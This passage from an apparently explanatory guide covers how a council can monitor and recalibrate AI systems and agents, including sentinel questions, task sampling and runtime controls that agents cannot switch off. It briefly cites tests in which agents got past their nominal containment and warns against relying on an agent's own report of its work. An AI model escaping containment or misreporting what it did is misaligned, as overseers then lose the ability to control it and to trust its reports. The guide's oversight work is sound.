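A supplier may change its model without telling anyone. The council can check for this by asking the system the same few hundred questions every day and marking the answers. Pan and colleagues list errors on such "sentinel" cases among the warning signs of drift. Neither the supplier nor the people who fit the predictor should receive these questions, because a system trained on them will keep answering them correctly even if it gets worse at others.

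Retesting an agent can be expensive, so developers would like to run only some of the tasks. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 ways of choosing a subset without running the agent first. One of them groups tasks by features such as software project and description length, then takes a task from each group in turn. In one favourable example, an agent using GPT 5.2 Codex ran 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, chosen this way. This cut the cost from $225 to $47, and the estimated success rate was 0.8 points off. A random sample of 100 tasks would be off by about 3 points on average.

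Other ways of choosing tasks find more failures than random sampling does. When a language model picked the tasks it rated hardest, the agent failed 53.0% of them, compared with 27.4% of randomly chosen tasks. This helps a developer who wants failures to study, but a predictor recalibrated on those tasks alone would predict that the agent fails about half the time. Recalibration needs a random sample, or one that the operator can reweight to correct for how the tasks were chosen.

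The audit results also show which repair is needed. If the predictor still ranks questions well but its probabilities are wrong, recalibration may be enough. In the mathematics experiments, 25 marked answers brought average errors below the target. If the ranking has failed, the council needs a new predictor or better features. If it has failed on only one topic, such as paper collection, the council can send questions on that topic to staff until someone corrects the system.

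After recalibrating, the council should test the new threshold on marked answers that weren't used to set it, because chance in the first sample could make the threshold look better than it is.

### Additional checks for agents

An agent can do harm before anyone evaluates its work, so an operator has to check its actions during the run. Pan and colleagues recommend sending every tool call, credential request, record change and external message through a separate control that the agent can't alter or switch off. Fixed rules block clearly forbidden actions. A monitor also checks the whole sequence of actions, because steps that are ordinary individually may not fit the task when taken together. Depending on the risk, the control can record more detail, pause the agent, ask a person to confirm, block the action or isolate the system. Pan and colleagues cite cybersecurity tests in which agents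 got past their nominal containment, which is a good reason to keep the control outside the agent.

A success predictor can update its estimate during a run, so each stage needs its own calibration check. In the earlier permit example, an agent that gets each of 20 steps right 98% of the time has a 67% chance of success at the start and an 82% chance after ten correct steps. If the council pools the predictions from all stages, errors at the start can cancel errors later on. The council also has to count runs instead of predictions, because twenty predictions from one run share a single outcome. The 383 labels needed to detect a rise from 5% to 8% must therefore come from 383 separate runs.

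Stopping a run causes the same problem as refusing a question. If the monitor stops every run whose estimated chance of success falls below 20%, the council never learns how many would have succeeded. Counting them all as failures would make every stop look correct. To estimate the number, the council can let a random share of these runs continue, but it can't let an agent take real payments for a test. The continued runs need a copy of the database and a dummy payment service that behave enough like the real ones for the results to apply in deployment.

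When the run ends, the operator should check the final state instead of relying on the agent's report. For the permit, a program can confirm that the record shows the new address, that the resident paid once and that no other record changed. These checks don't show whether the agent checked the resident's identity, so the operator also needs a record of the agent's steps. Pan and colleagues propose logging the system's configuration, the information it retrieved, the tools it used, permissions, human interventions, outside effects and any recovery from errors.

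### What regulators ask for

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. It doesn't prescribe an audit rate or a test for predictors. Under an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, the rules for high-risk systems apply to the uses listed in the Act from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws from 2 August 2028. A help desk that only answers questions would probably not count as high-risk, but a system that decides who receives public benefits would.

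Guidance from NIST, the US government's standards institute, is voluntary, so it has no effective date. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework has four parts, which Pan and colleagues summarise as accountability, understanding the context, measurement and risk reduction. Measurement includes testing and monitoring. A 2026 NIST draft, TEVV-Athlon, adds a four-stage method: stating the objectives, designing evaluations for the context, measuring, and questioning the evidence.
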